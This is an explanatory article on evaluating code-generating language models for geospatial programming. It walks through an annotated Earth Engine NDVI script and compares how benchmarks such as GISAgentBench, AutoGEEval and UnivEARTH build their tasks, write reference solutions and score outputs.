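# Evaluating Code-Generating Language Models on Domain-Specific Programming, with Geospatial and Remote-Sensing Scripts as the Main Example

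## Domain-specific code and one satellite-imagery script

A code-generating language model writes computer programs from descriptions in ordinary words. Like a chatbot, it takes in text and predicts what should come next, one short piece at a time, until the program is complete. Most of its skill comes from the code in its training data. Chen, Tworek and colleagues (2021), in *Evaluating Large Language Models Trained on Code*, trained OpenAI's early model Codex on 159 gigabytes of Python files from 54 million public repositories on the code-sharing site GitHub. Codex could not run the programs it wrote. Newer models usually work as agents, which write code, run it, read the result and revise the code, repeating these steps as needed. Sharma, Thorat and Chopra (2026), in *Frontier Coding Agents Use Metaprogramming to Adapt to Unfamiliar Programming Languages*, gave six such agents a workspace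 where they could edit files, run programs any number of times and submit up to three answers per problem.

A coding benchmark is a fixed set of programming tasks with a way to check the answers. HumanEval, which OpenAI released with Codex in July 2021, set the pattern. For each of its 164 problems, the model gets the first line of a Python function, with the function's name and inputs, and a short description of what the function should do. The model writes the rest. The benchmark's software then runs the function on test inputs, with an average of 7.7 tests per problem, and compares the outputs with the right answers. One of the easier problems is to write a function that adds one to every number in a list, so the list 1, 2, 3 should become 2, 3, 4.

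Chen and colleagues wrote the problems by hand because GitHub, and therefore the training data, already contained solutions to many published exercises. They ran the generated code rather than comparing its text with a reference solution because two programs can do the same thing with almost no shared wording, and Codex's wrong programs often resembled the reference solution more closely than its correct ones did. The largest Codex model solved 28.8% of the problems with one attempt at each. By May 2024, OpenAI's GPT-4o solved 90.2%, which leaves HumanEval little room to distinguish between strong models. Later benchmarks have kept its format of a described function plus tests.

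### What a specialised field adds

Solving a HumanEval problem requires only Python and the few lines of the request. Much professional code is domain-specific, meaning that its correctness also depends on a field's own data, libraries and conventions. *Can large language models generate geospatial code?* (Hou, Shen and colleagues, 2024) gives examples from outside geography: Bioconductor for genomic data, QuantLib for pricing financial derivatives, and RDKit for molecules. All three build on general-purpose languages (R, C++ and Python), so the syntax is familiar to any programmer. But writing domain-specific code also requires knowing which functions exist and what they accept, what the field's data objects contain, which datasets the platform stores and under what names, and many habits that practitioners rarely write down.

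*Evaluation of Code LLMs on Geospatial Code Generation* (Gramacki, Martins and Szymański, 2024) includes a sample problem on computing the mean area of the buildings in a table of map shapes. The solution is a single line that averages the areas. The line is correct Python for any such table, but the units of the result depend on the table's coordinate reference system (CRS), the rule that turns stored coordinates into positions on Earth. If the coordinates are degrees of longitude and latitude, the line returns the mean in square degrees instead of square metres, and square degrees aren't a useful unit for the area of a building.

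Models also see less of this code in training. Gramacki and colleagues thought that public repositories "probably" hold far fewer examples for geospatial libraries than for general data-science ones, and *A Survey on LLM-based Code Generation …* (2024) describes the same scarcity for languages built for a single field. Jain, Kwiatkowski and colleagues (2024) studied a related case, calls to Amazon and Microsoft cloud services, in *On Mitigating Code LLM Hallucinations with API Documentation*. They wrote 622 short Python tasks that stop just before such a call, and looked up how often each function occurs in The Stack v2, a large public collection of training code. GPT-4o (May 2024 version) completed the call validly 93.7% of the time for functions that occurred more than 100 times in the collection, and 38.6% of the time for those that occurred ten times or fewer.

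That is a large gap for a model that scored 90.2% on HumanEval, but it is a gap in memory, and documentation can help fill it. When Jain and colleagues put the right function's specification into the prompt of a much smaller model, StarCoder2-3B, its share of valid calls across all tasks rose from 41.8% to 86.8%. A 2026 agent that can open the documentation should therefore make fewer errors with rare function names than GPT-4o did from memory. But a call counts as valid if the function exists and the arguments fit it, so a valid call can still use the wrong dataset or the wrong month.

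### A script for the NDVI of one field

The main example here is Earth Engine, Google's cloud platform for analysing satellite and map data. Its catalogue holds more than 90 petabytes of data in over 1,000 datasets (Google Cloud, *Google Earth Engine*). This is far too much to download, so users write short Python or JavaScript scripts that run on Google's computers, where the data are stored. Writing these scripts takes knowledge of satellite datasets and map projections as well as programming (Wu, Shen and colleagues, 2025, *AutoGEEval*), which is much of the reason people want a language model to do it.

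A typical request is for the mean NDVI of a field in a given month. NDVI is a vegetation index. Chlorophyll absorbs red light while green leaves scatter near-infrared light, so a healthy crop looks dark in red and bright in near-infrared, and the index measures the contrast:

NDVI = (near-infrared − red) / (near-infrared + red)

NDVI runs from −1 to 1. Sentinel Hub's *Normalized difference vegetation index* associates values near zero with rock, sand or snow, values of about 0.2 to 0.4 with shrub and grassland, and values approaching 1 with dense forest. A pixel with red 400 and near-infrared 3600 has a difference of 3200 and a sum of 4000, so its NDVI is 0.80.

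The script below computes the index using images from Sentinel-2, a European satellite mission. The comment `# unchecked` marks each line that contains a choice Python cannot check.

```python
import ee
ee.Initialize(project='my-project')

field = ee.Geometry.Polygon([[
    [5.600, 52.500], [5.606, 52.500],
    [5.606, 52.504], [5.600, 52.504]]])                    # unchecked

images = ee.ImageCollection('COPERNICUS/S2_SR_HARMONIZED') # unchecked
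scores = ee.ImageCollection('GOOGLE/CLOUD_SCORE_PLUS/V1/S2_HARMONIZED')

def mask_clouds(image):
    clear = image.select('cs_cdf').gte(0.60)               # unchecked
    return image.updateMask(clear)

composite = (images
    .filterBounds(field)
    .filterDate('2025-07-01', '2025-08-01')                # unchecked
    .linkCollection(scores, ['cs_cdf'])
    .map(mask_clouds)
    .median())                                             # unchecked

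ndvi = composite.normalizedDifference(['B8', 'B4'])        # unchecked

result = ndvi.reduceRegion(
    reducer=ee.Reducer.mean(),                             # unchecked
    geometry=field,
    scale=10)                                              # unchecked

print(result.get('nd').getInfo())
```

The first two lines of the script load Earth Engine's Python library and connect to a user's project. The polygon that follows marks the field, a rectangle of about 400 by 450 metres in the Dutch province of Flevoland. Earth Engine expects longitude first, but many people write latitude first. Swapping the numbers would put the field in the Indian Ocean, off Somalia, and Python would not flag the mistake because both versions are valid lists of numbers.

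The catalogue name `COPERNICUS/S2_SR_HARMONIZED` refers to a collection of surface reflectance data, which give the share of sunlight that the ground reflects, corrected for the atmosphere. The stored values are reflectance times 10,000, so the 400 and 3600 above stand for 4% and 36%. That factor cancels out of the NDVI formula, but an added constant does not. According to Google's catalogue, scenes processed under the newer rules, from 25 January 2022 on, have 1000 added to their values, and the harmonized collection subtracts it to restore the old range. The older collection, `COPERNICUS/S2_SR`, which many existing scripts use, leaves the 1000 in. The same pixel would then read 1400 and 4600, and its NDVI would be 3200 / 6000, or 0.53.

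`filterBounds` keeps the images that touch the field, without cropping them, and `filterDate` keeps those from July 2025. The script uses 1 August as the end date because the end date is exclusive, so 31 July would leave out the last day of the month. Google lists a revisit interval of five days for Sentinel-2, so July offers about six passes over the field, some of them cloudy. With so few images, losing even one can change the result.

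Clouds are bright in both the red and near-infrared bands and pull NDVI towards zero, so the script masks them. Google's companion dataset, *Cloud Score+ S2_HARMONIZED V1*, gives every Sentinel-2 pixel a score from 0 (hidden) to 1 (clear). `linkCollection` attaches the score called `cs_cdf` to the matching image, and `mask_clouds` hides every pixel that scores below 0.60. Google says thresholds between 0.50 and 0.65 generally work well, with higher ones removing more haze and thin cloud, so 0.60 and 0.55 are both reasonable. Older scripts often use the `QA60` band for the mask instead, but it has no data between 25 January 2022 and 28 February 2024.

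The script next combines the month's images into one. `median()` takes the middle value of each band at each pixel, a common choice because an occasional cloud missed by the mask has little effect on the result. An analyst could equally well compute NDVI for each date first and then take the median. Suppose one pixel has three clear dates, with red at 400, 600 and 1200 and near-infrared at 3600, 2400 and 3000. The NDVI values are 0.80, 0.60 and 0.43, so their median is 0.60. Taking the median of each band first gives 600 for red and 3000 for near-infrared, which produces an NDVI of 0.67. Both are defensible readings of "NDVI in July", and the request doesn't specify which one the user meant.

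On Sentinel-2, `B8` is near-infrared and `B4` is red. `normalizedDifference` subtracts the second band from the first and divides by their sum, so reversing their order turns 0.80 into −0.80. Band numbers also differ between satellites. Google's example for this function uses Landsat 8, where near-infrared is band 5. On Sentinel-2, `B5` is at the edge of the red, with a wavelength of about 704 nanometres, compared with 835 for `B8`. A Sentinel-2 script that uses `B5` as near-infrared will still run, but it will calculate a different index.

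The script uses `reduceRegion` to average the pixels inside the field. According to Google's *Statistics of an Image Region*, `ee.Reducer.mean()` weights each pixel by the share of it that lies inside the polygon and drops pixels with less than about 1/256 inside. The unweighted version counts a pixel fully if its centre is inside and otherwise ignores it. Roughly one in ten of this field's 1,800 or so pixels touches the boundary, so the two versions will differ a little, and by more if a road or ditch runs along the edge.

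`scale=10` sets the pixel size to 10 metres, the native size of both bands. Google advises users always to give a scale, because after a chain of steps Earth Engine may have no obvious scale to use and then defaults to 1 degree, as happens with a median composite. The field covers about 0.0024% of a one-degree cell, well under the 1/256 needed for a pixel to be included, so without the scale the script should find no pixel to average and return nothing. For a whole province it would return a number based on a few enormous pixels, which is worse because the error is harder to notice.

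**The last line.** Up to this point the script has computed nothing. `composite`, `ndvi` and `result` are what Google's *Client vs. Server* calls proxy objects: handles for things on Google's servers, with no data inside. They describe a calculation. Google's *Deferred Execution* explains that the library encodes this description as structured text and sends it off only on an explicit request. In this script `getInfo()` is that request. It waits for the servers to finish and brings back an ordinary Python number. (`nd` is the name that `normalizedDifference` gives to its output band.)

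A misspelt catalogue name in such a script therefore causes an error only at the end, when the servers try to open the dataset, not on the line where it appears. A Python `if` also can't test the server-side value behind a proxy. For example, the branch under `if ee.Number(result.get('nd')).gt(0.5):` runs for bare soil as well as for the dense vegetation it appears to test for, because Python treats the proxy as true whatever value the servers would compute. Google documents the same problem with an example in which a Python `if` treats a false server-side value as true.

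Python catches a missing bracket or an undefined variable, and Earth Engine also checks that datasets and bands exist, but the choices marked `# unchecked` mostly get past both. Pothuri, Jiang and colleagues (2026) warn in *GISAgentBench* that a workflow can finish without an error and still be spatially wrong. One of their tasks closely resembles this script, computing mean NDVI for each municipality from aerial photographs. A benchmark therefore can't establish that code is right just by running it, and a stored answer is only as good as the choices behind it. A HumanEval problem has one correct output for each test input, but "mean NDVI of this field in July" has several unless the task also fixes the dataset, the cloud threshold, the order of the steps and the scale.

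### From question banks to agents

Tools that helped people write geospatial scripts existed before anyone evaluated language models on the task. Wu and colleagues mention a script generator for Earth Engine in 2018 and code suggestions from the mapping company Esri in 2021. They date the research field to October 2024, when two evaluations appeared. Hou and colleagues built a large bank of questions about geospatial platforms, functions and datasets, including some code-writing tasks graded by experts or a language model. Gramacki and colleagues followed HumanEval and wrote Python functions with automatic tests. In the same month, *GeoCode-GPT* (2024) introduced the first language model tuned specifically for geospatial code. In May 2025, Wu and colleagues introduced automatic tests for Earth Engine code, one library function at a time. Research then moved from single functions to agents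 that carry out a whole analysis with the tools of a geographic information system (GIS), the software professionals use to store and analyse map data. In April 2026, *GeoAgentBench* took its tasks largely from textbooks and earlier benchmarks and had agents execute them with GIS tools. In August, Pothuri and colleagues used questions that working analysts had asked on a public forum and checked the agents' output files against stored correct ones.

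## How real scripts and practitioner questions become test tasks

Benchmark developers have to settle the choices that a request such as "NDVI in July" leaves open, because a program will compare every answer with a stored one. They usually find a source of problems, discard the unsuitable ones, and rewrite the rest as self-contained tasks. Then they write a reference solution for each task, run it to get the reference output, and have experts check the result. Each task also has to specify the answer's format, such as a file with certain columns and units, or a correct analysis could fail because of a column name.

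GISAgentBench, which Pothuri and colleagues published in August 2026, is an unusually well documented example. Its appendix includes the keyword lists, the filter thresholds and much of the text of the prompts for the language models that helped build the benchmark.

### From 110,000 forum threads to 349 tasks

Pothuri and colleagues drew their tasks from GIS Stack Exchange, the largest public question-and-answer site for GIS practitioners. They downloaded about 110,000 threads with their answers and ended up with 349 tasks.

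| Step | Left afterwards | Who or what decided |
|---|---|---|
| Download | about 110,000 threads | |
| Keyword filter | about 27,000 | fixed rules |
| Quick screening | about 6,000 | GPT-5-mini |
| Strict screening | about 2,000 | GPT-5-mini |
| Drafting, reference solutions, review, removal of duplicates | 349 tasks | language models and three GIS experts |

The keyword filter counts words that suggest a geospatial job, such as "shapefile", "buffer" and "zonal statistics". It rejects a thread that scores too low, describes its problem in fewer than 420 characters, or contains fewer than two terms that refer to actual data, such as ".tif" or "road network". Near-duplicates and posts about software setup or map appearance are also removed.

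GPT-5-mini, a small OpenAI model, then screened the remaining threads twice. The quick pass rejected threads without a clear spatial goal and questions about licences, script bugs, file formats or slow software. The strict pass kept a thread only if the problem took more than one operation, the same inputs would always give the same output, and the same problem could be posed with other data. A GIS expert checked each draft of the screening instructions against batches of 50 to 100 threads, and the team revised the instructions until the model's selection agreed with the expert's.

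Next, a language model rewrote each remaining thread as a task with an objective, input files, constraints and an "output contract", which lists the required file, columns, CRS and tolerances. The model was told not to invent data or change the question, and the team dropped any draft that required either. The final step made the largest proportional cut, from 2,000 tasks to 349. It removed tasks that had no workable reference solution, were ambiguous or too short, or amounted to the same sequence of operations as another task.

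One finished task is to compute NDVI at each address point in the Randstad, the urban west of the Netherlands, from an aerial photograph supplied with the task. The constraints specify that near-infrared is band 1, red is band 2, and NDVI is null where either band has no data or the two add up to zero. The output must be a point file in the Dutch national CRS that keeps all the original columns and adds one called NDVI, rounded to four decimals. The reference solution takes nine steps to compute the index for the whole photograph and then read off its values at the points. Anthropic's Claude 4.6 Opus instead read the two bands at each point, then computed the index, and passed with the same values.

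Most of the risky choices in the Earth Engine script for the Flevoland field don't arise here. The agent doesn't have to choose a collection, set a date range or cloud threshold, or remember band numbers. It still has to handle coordinates, missing values and the output file correctly.

GIS experts also tagged each task with the pitfalls it contains before any agent ran, so nobody could fit the tags to the agents' failures. The most common pitfall is a mismatch between coordinate systems, which occurs in 244 of the 349 tasks. In 180 tasks, the result depends on how the solver treats boundaries, for example whether a feature that only touches a line counts as inside it. Faulty shapes affect 113 tasks, missing pixels 90 and mismatched units 47. Many tasks have several tags.

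### Moving a problem to a new place

Since the forum is public, a language model may have seen the accepted answers in training. Pothuri and colleagues therefore moved every problem to one of six areas: the San Francisco Bay Area (99 tasks), the Randstad (91), New York City (51), the Denver Front Range (40), Houston (40) and South Florida (28). They kept the aim of the analysis, the spatial relations and the role of each dataset, but the location, files, column names and resulting numbers changed. For example, a question about which wells lie near a river in one county could become a question about schools and canals in Houston.

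The team is right that the new version's numbers haven't been published, but the method in the accepted answer will usually still work in Houston, so an agent that remembers it keeps an advantage. Analysts also reuse methods from the forum, and it would be odd to call that cheating. But we can't tell from a pass whether the agent worked out the method or recalled it.

Official data are sometimes too clean to reproduce the problem in a forum question, such as one about overlapping land parcels. The team therefore enlarged a sample of parcels so that they overlapped their neighbours, and added narrow slivers to other layers. They fixed the random seeds so that anyone who rebuilds the data gets the same defects. The released tasks use three of these altered layers. Other oddities in the data look unplanned. The appendix lists the Dutch elevation grid under EPSG:4269, a North American coordinate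 system, and Denver's under EPSG:4258, a European one.

Five of the six areas are in the United States, and all six have rich open data. The image files are elevation models, aerial photographs, scanned old maps, a land-cover map and some cost and hazard surfaces. They include no series of satellite images, so no task depends on masking clouds or choosing dates.

Moving an Earth Engine script would be harder, because the number of usable images varies by location. Sentinel-2 usually captures some clear images of Flevoland in July, but July is monsoon season on the west coast of India, and there may be no clear image of a field all month. The same request could then have no answer, and the benchmark's makers would have to run the script for each new location to find out.

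### Reference solutions and expert review

Pothuri and colleagues had Anthropic's Claude Fable 5 write the reference solutions and excluded it from the models they tested. Unlike the agents, it could open the input data directly and write any Python to establish the right result. But the final solution could use only the 128 GIS tools in the agents' harness, the software that gives a model its tools and limits during a test. The team ran each solution in that harness to produce the stored output file, so at least one sequence of tool calls is known to produce it. The solutions take 2 to 43 tool calls, with a mean of 11.7.

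Automated checks caught nonexistent tools and misspelt arguments. Three GIS experts, all co-authors, checked whether each solution computed the right thing by tracing it by hand, inspecting the intermediate files and looking at the resulting maps.

They found several kinds of silent error, which let a solution finish but return a plausible, wrong result. Some solutions measured areas in degree-based units, the same mistake as in the building-area example from Gramacki and colleagues. Some computed slope from an elevation grid that was still in degrees. Others read a column that no earlier step had created, which left the reference answer empty or zero throughout. Still others measured shapes before repairing them. The tasks themselves also had faults, such as an output contract that relied on a column name missing from the request.

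So even with free access to the data, one of the strongest models of mid-2026 made the errors that the benchmark is meant to detect. The expert review was therefore necessary, and the quality of the stored answers depends heavily on how thorough it was.

### Documentation, textbooks and NASA articles

Other benchmarks start from other sources, and the source limits what a benchmark can measure.

**Function documentation.** Wu and colleagues built AutoGEEval from Google's reference pages for Earth Engine, which cover 1,374 functions. They tried every function by hand, dropped the ones that no longer worked, and made one task for each of the remaining 1,325. The preprint lists 43 dropped functions, but the correct number is 49, since dropping 43 would leave 1,331.

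Alibaba's Qwen2.5-Max drafted the tasks from the documentation. Each task has a function header with a short description, reference code, test inputs, an output type, a place to save the result and an expected answer. Five experts checked the drafts, corrected faulty ones, and ran the reference code to get the expected answers. The model under test receives the header and description and must write the function body.

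This gives very broad coverage and can show exactly which functions a model misuses. But the drafting instructions told Qwen2.5-Max to build each header from the name of the Earth Engine function, so the task for `normalizedDifference` has the header name `imageNormalizedDifferenceTask`. The header reveals which function to call and the test supplies the inputs, so the task doesn't test whether a model can link a question about crop health to NDVI or identify `B8` as the near-infrared band on Sentinel-2.

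Writing one task per function also gives rare functions as much weight as common ones. In AutoGEEval, 174 tasks return text and only 17 return an image collection, although a typical satellite script starts from an image collection and may not need any text functions. In June 2025, Hou, Shen and colleagues released AutoGEEval++, which adds combined and themed tests to the single-function ones and has 6,365 test cases in all. These additions are closer to real scripts, where the output of one function becomes the input of the next.

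A whole problem tests more than a single function call does. *The Cloud-Based Geospatial Benchmark* (Cardille, Johnston and colleagues, 2025) contains 45 practical questions with short numerical answers. Some came from an Earth Engine textbook, and experts wrote the others. Experts also supplied the reference solutions. In folia's *CBGB Benchmarks*, which converts 43 of the problems for another mapping platform, one easy question is to find the area of the United States watershed with the code 0707. The expected answer is 3,084,127.799 hectares. Harder questions involve training a classifier or combining several years of images.

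A single number is easy to check, and a model has to get a complete analysis right to reach it. But when the number is wrong, it is hard to tell which step failed. With 45 questions, each one moves the score by more than two percentage points.

Tutorials have a different weakness, because their exercises are usually written to teach one technique and so use clean data and short solutions. Pothuri and colleagues report that reference solutions for GeoAnalystBench's 50 tasks, which come from textbooks and tutorials, average about 6 steps, compared with nearly 12 for the forum-based tasks. GeoCode-Bench, an older question bank by Hou and colleagues, tests even less coding. According to Wu and colleagues, it consists mainly of multiple-choice, true/false and open-ended questions, and the first two kinds require no code.

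NASA's Earth Observatory website publishes articles that explain what satellites have observed. *Towards LLM Agents for Earth Observation* (Kao, Zhao and colleagues, 2026) turns these articles into UnivEARTH, a benchmark of yes/no questions. One question is whether the urban area of Naivasha, Kenya, grew between 1986 and 2000. The model has to support its answer with Earth Engine code and find suitable data in the catalogue on its own.

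Three annotators, with some help from language models, wrote the questions and noted the sentences that supported each answer. They then checked that Earth Engine holds the necessary data. Many articles about sulphur dioxide, for example, rely on an instrument whose data Earth Engine lacks, and the alternative dataset starts only in 2018. The first version had 140 questions, and the version at the ACL 2026 conference adds 268, for a total of 408.

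The reviewers were computer-science students, who compared the answers with the articles. In the first version, they initially agreed on the yes/no answer for 90.1% of the questions, but they agreed on whether the text supported it for only 73.2%. The team revised the questions until the reviewers agreed on every answer. This process tests whether a question matches its article, and it can miss specialist errors. One of the paper's three sample questions is about nitrogen oxide in the Northern Hemisphere, but the supporting sentences printed with it are about methane. This may be only a mistake in the printed table, but an atmospheric scientist would probably have caught it.

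UnivEARTH's answers come from articles by NASA's writers rather than from a language model, but a careful analysis in Earth Engine can give a different answer from the article, for instance because it defines "urban" differently. A model that guesses on a yes/no question also has an even chance of being right, and it may already know the article. Slonim, Slobodkin and colleagues (2026), in *Google Earth AI Geospatial Reasoning Agent*, asked models to solve UnivEARTH's questions without requiring them to write code. Gemini 3.1 Pro and Gemini 3.8 Flash both scored above 85 out of 100 in every set-up, including without access to Earth Engine.

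Slonim and colleagues, mostly at Google, built GeoKTools, a benchmark of 305 questions generated from 92 expert-written templates. A fixed program computes the answer to each question. The team varied the number of tool types a question requires, from one to four, to measure how models perform as problems get longer. Questions collected from a forum don't allow this control, but these are less varied because all 305 follow one of 92 patterns.

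### What a clean task leaves out

The filters for GISAgentBench show what is lost when practitioner questions become test tasks. The screening instructions exclude crashing scripts, files that won't open and unreadable maps, although these are real problems for analysts. They also exclude requests for general advice, and later steps remove problems that depend on manual choices or missing data. Each rule has sound reasons, but together they leave only the part of the job that starts after somebody has formulated the problem and gathered the data.

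GISAgentBench also gives its agents a fixed set of tools, the 128 functions in the harness. The agents never write their own scripts, so a score reflects how well they choose, configure and order operations but is weak evidence of how well they write code. Slonim and colleagues criticize geospatial benchmarks that fix both the tools and the data, because in practice a question rarely comes with the data needed to answer it, and finding that data is part of the work. For the field in Flevoland, that work would include choosing the harmonized Sentinel-2 collection over the older one.

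Some ambiguity remains even after this cleaning. One GISAgentBench task is to place a point inside each neighbourhood polygon in the San Francisco Bay Area, and many points would qualify. DeepSeek-V4-Pro chose its points and then converted the coordinates, while the reference solution converts first and then chooses. The same tool picks different points depending on the order, so DeepSeek's answer failed even though its points also lie inside the polygons. The constraints include "use EPSG:26910 for coordinate computation", which suggests the expected order, but a reasonable analyst could take it to apply only to the output coordinates.

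Another task is to draw polygons around connected areas near Denver where the slope is at least 20%, on a 10-metre grid. The only elevation file listed for Denver is called `dem_81m`. If the name gives the cell size, the agent has to interpolate from 81-metre cells, and the task doesn't specify a method. It also doesn't specify whether two cells that touch only at a corner are connected, although a land-cover task in the same benchmark does. Either choice can change the polygons, and the outputs have to match the expected ones almost exactly. None of the six agents passed. Pothuri and colleagues attribute Claude 4.6 Opus's failure to an unnecessary step, which may be right, but the missing details could also have caused failures.

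More constraints would fix both tasks, but each one removes a decision that a practitioner would have to make, and poor decisions of this kind cause silent errors in real scripts. A benchmark with one stored answer per task can't avoid this trade-off.

Slonim and colleagues tried the opposite approach in a second benchmark, GeoExpertQueries. Its 101 problems come from practitioners' work and stay open-ended, so an agent may, for example, assess flood risk from official flood maps or from a simulation. The team compares the agent's analysis with an expert workflow instead of a stored number. This approach keeps much more of the original problem, but a language model has to do the grading.

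Most clean tasks also have an answer, which real questions sometimes don't. UnivEARTH has no question whose correct answer is "inconclusive", a limitation acknowledged in its paper, and every GISAgentBench task has a solution by design. These benchmarks therefore don't penalise an agent for always producing a number. *OGD4All* (2026) includes 30 questions that the available datasets can't answer in its benchmark on the city of Zurich's open data, and a good system has to recognise this. An Earth Engine benchmark could do the same, for instance by requesting Sentinel-2 images from before the satellites' launch.

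### When a model writes the task and the answer

Language models make it practical to build large benchmarks. Experts wrote the 45 questions and solutions used by Cardille and colleagues, while Qwen2.5-Max drafted 1,325 for AutoGEEval. But a model can put the same misunderstanding into the task, the reference code and the expected answer. For example, it might draft a task about images from July and set the end date to 31 July, which leaves out that day because Earth Engine excludes the end date. The code still runs, and its output becomes the expected answer. A model that correctly uses 1 August then fails because its result is different.

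Expert review is the main protection, but a reviewer reading a finished solution can miss errors they might notice if they solved the problem independently. For example, `filterDate('2025-07-01', '2025-07-31')` leaves out July 31 because the end date is exclusive, and a reviewer may well overlook this. For GeoExpertQueries, Slonim and colleagues had three experts write separate workflows for each problem, without knowing which tools Google's agent had, and merged them into a consensus. This exposes disagreements between the experts before anyone tests a model. It also takes three times the expert work, which helps explain why the benchmark has only 101 problems.

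Model-written references could also favour related models, which may make the same choices as the model that wrote them when several answers are defensible. Seven of the 18 models that Wu and colleagues tested came from Alibaba, the company behind Qwen2.5-Max. Pothuri and colleagues excluded Claude Fable 5 from their test but included Claude 4.6 Opus, also from Anthropic. Claude 4.6 Opus came second in their July 2026 runs, solving 29.5% of tasks, while Gemini 3.1 Pro solved 32.7%. A large advantage for Anthropic's model therefore seems unlikely, though a small one could easily go unnoticed.

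GISAgentBench drops tasks that lack a workable reference solution, so it mostly contains problems that Claude Fable 5 solved or appeared to solve. If Claude Fable 5 got one wrong and the reviewers missed the mistake, a stronger model that answers correctly will be marked wrong. This problem will grow as models improve. There are already some signs of faulty tasks. Of the 1,381 wrong runs that Pothuri and colleagues analysed, 13.8% involved tasks on which every model failed alike, which they take as a sign of a problem with the task more than with the agent.

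A recheck could sensibly start with these tasks, but checking only these would miss any wrong reference solution that some of the tested models happen to match. To find those errors, experts could solve a random sample of perhaps 50 tasks without seeing the reference solutions, and then examine every disagreement.

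## Scoring by running the code

Execution-based scoring means running the generated code and comparing its output with the reference output. This is easy in HumanEval, because its functions mostly return a number, a short list or a piece of text that can be checked for an exact match. Earth Engine code can return a polygon, a table of municipalities or an image with millions of pixels, and two correct programs may produce results that differ in the sixth decimal place or in the order of the rows. The makers of an Earth Engine benchmark therefore have to decide which differences to accept, and their decision can change the score substantially.

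### One answer from start to finish

Take AutoGEEval's task for the function `normalizedDifference`. The model receives the header and description, and a correct answer would look roughly like this:

```python
def imageNormalizedDifferenceTask(image, bands):
    return image.normalizedDifference(bands)
```

The function needs values for `image` and `bands` before it can run. The benchmark's submission program takes them from a parameter list stored with the task. The list contains the band names themselves, but it can't hold an Earth Engine image, so it contains a few lines of Python that fetch one during the test.

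The submission program then runs the function from the tester's computer. Wu and colleagues chose Earth Engine's Python interface over the JavaScript one because JavaScript runs inside Google's web editor, where an outside program can't start a script or collect its error messages.

The function returns a proxy, so AutoGEEval has to request the result before it can be compared. It uses `getInfo()` for numbers and other small objects, and downloads images as arrays of pixel values. The output goes to a location that the task specifies. A second program, which is ordinary code and not a language model, reads the output, applies the comparison for the task's output type, and returns pass or fail. Code that crashes or runs for more than 180 seconds fails without any comparison.

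GISAgentBench works on local files instead. Pothuri and colleagues run all the geospatial processing on one machine with 32 processor cores, in a container, which is a sealed software environment with fixed versions of every library. Only the language models depend on a remote service, so anyone who has the agents' recorded tool calls can reproduce the scores. However, the benchmark can only use data small enough to ship with the tasks. Even so, one step, a spatial join over 939,821 address points, took 2,633 seconds.

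### Comparison rules by output type

AutoGEEval covers 26 Earth Engine data types, but many look alike once they reach the tester's computer, so a smaller set of rules is enough.

| Output | Comparison with the expected answer |
|---|---|
| Number | as a decimal number |
| Text, true or false | as text |
| List or small array | element by element |
| Dictionary | each key and its value |
| Date | as a timestamp in milliseconds |
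| Geometry, feature, feature collection | shapes only |
| Image | pixel by pixel; for large images, a sample from the centre with a tolerance of 0.001 |
| Image collection | merged into one image, then compared as an image |

The tolerance of 0.001 is an absolute difference, so its strictness depends on the units. In an NDVI image, it allows a difference such as that between 0.800 and 0.801, which is sensible. In an elevation model in metres, it allows a difference of one millimetre. Raw Sentinel-2 values are whole numbers up to about 10,000, so they must match exactly.

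The dictionary rule also covers filters, reducers and several other objects that aren't results in the ordinary sense. For these types, AutoGEEval runs the code but compares descriptions of the objects. A filter, for example, is an instruction such as "keep images with less than 20% cloud", and its dictionary describes the instruction, not the images it would select. Two filters that always select the same images can therefore fail to match because their conditions are written differently.

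### Two significant figures

Every answer in CBGB, the benchmark of 45 Earth Engine questions by Cardille and colleagues, is a number, so one scoring rule is enough. Slonim and colleagues, who reran the questions in October 2026, describe the original criterion as a match to two significant figures. The United States watershed has an area of 3,084,127.799 hectares, so any answer that rounds to 3.1 million passes, from 3.05 million up to 3.15 million. Small differences in how a program measures area won't matter, but an answer in square kilometres will fail.

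Matching to two significant figures can reject a close answer and accept a less accurate one when the expected value is near a rounding boundary. Suppose the expected answer is 0.4451, which rounds to 0.45. If the checker rounds, a model's answer of 0.4449 becomes 0.44 and fails, although it is off by less than 0.05%. An answer of 0.4549 becomes 0.45 and passes, although it is off by 2.2%. If the checker truncates instead, the expected answer becomes 0.44, so 0.4449 passes and 0.4549 fails. Anyone who reimplements the checker should therefore find out whether it rounds or truncates, because "two significant figures" doesn't specify which.

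The leeway also depends on the leading digits. When the expected answer is 10, anything from 9.95 to 10.5 passes, up to 5% too high, while for 99 only 98.5 to 99.5 passes, about 0.5% either way. A tolerance set as a percentage of the expected answer avoids both problems. At 2%, for example, 0.4449 would pass and 0.4549 would fail.

A percentage still has to come from somewhere. A small test project offers a useful case, folia-bench's *Sentinel-2 NDVI (Iowa Farmland, Summer 2023)*, which runs the same reference workflow on several platforms. Earth Engine returns 0.7323 and the desktop program QGIS returns 0.7357. Neither platform is wrong, and the page expects some variation from cloud masking and from the way images from different dates are combined. The project uses a tolerance of 15%, so both pass. Under the other rules, the second platform would fail against the first:

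| Expected | Answer | Source of the difference | Two significant figures, rounded | Within 0.01% | Within 15% |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| 0.4451 | 0.4449 | made-up edge case | fail | fail | pass |
| 0.4451 | 0.4549 | made-up edge case | pass | fail | pass |
| 0.7323 | 0.7357 | Earth Engine against QGIS | fail | fail | pass |
| 0.60 | 0.67 | median taken after or before computing NDVI | fail | fail | pass |
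| 0.80 | 0.53 | added constant left in the older Sentinel-2 collection | fail | fail | fail |

The last two rows are the single-pixel examples from the Flevoland script. A tolerance of 15% works for both, since it accepts the two defensible readings of "NDVI in July" and rejects the real mistake. But for the Iowa task it accepts everything from about 0.62 to 0.84, and a script that used the wrong weeks of summer or the neighbouring farm would quite possibly produce a value in that range.

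I don't think any single percentage can fix this across tasks, so the tolerance should come from the task.

 

A benchmark's makers could run several defensible versions of the workflow, for instance with cloud thresholds of 0.50 and 0.65 and with both orders of the median, and set the tolerance just wide enough to cover the spread in their results. If known mistakes also fall within that tolerance, the request is too vague and needs more detail.

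### Strict success and closeness in GISAgentBench

GISAgentBench avoids most of this variation by supplying the data and specifying the method's details in the task, which lets it use a very small tolerance. Its agents call 128 fixed tools rather than writing free-form code, but its checker would work equally well on a generated script's output files. The checker is also one of the most carefully documented in the field.

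The main score is the strict task success rate, the share of tasks on which the output file passes every check. The checker first examines the file's CRS, geometry type, data types, required columns and, for images, the dimensions and the code for missing pixels. It then pairs the rows of the output with those of the reference file and compares the values. The task fails if any value falls outside the task's tolerance, which combines an absolute difference of 0.000001 with a relative difference of 0.01%.

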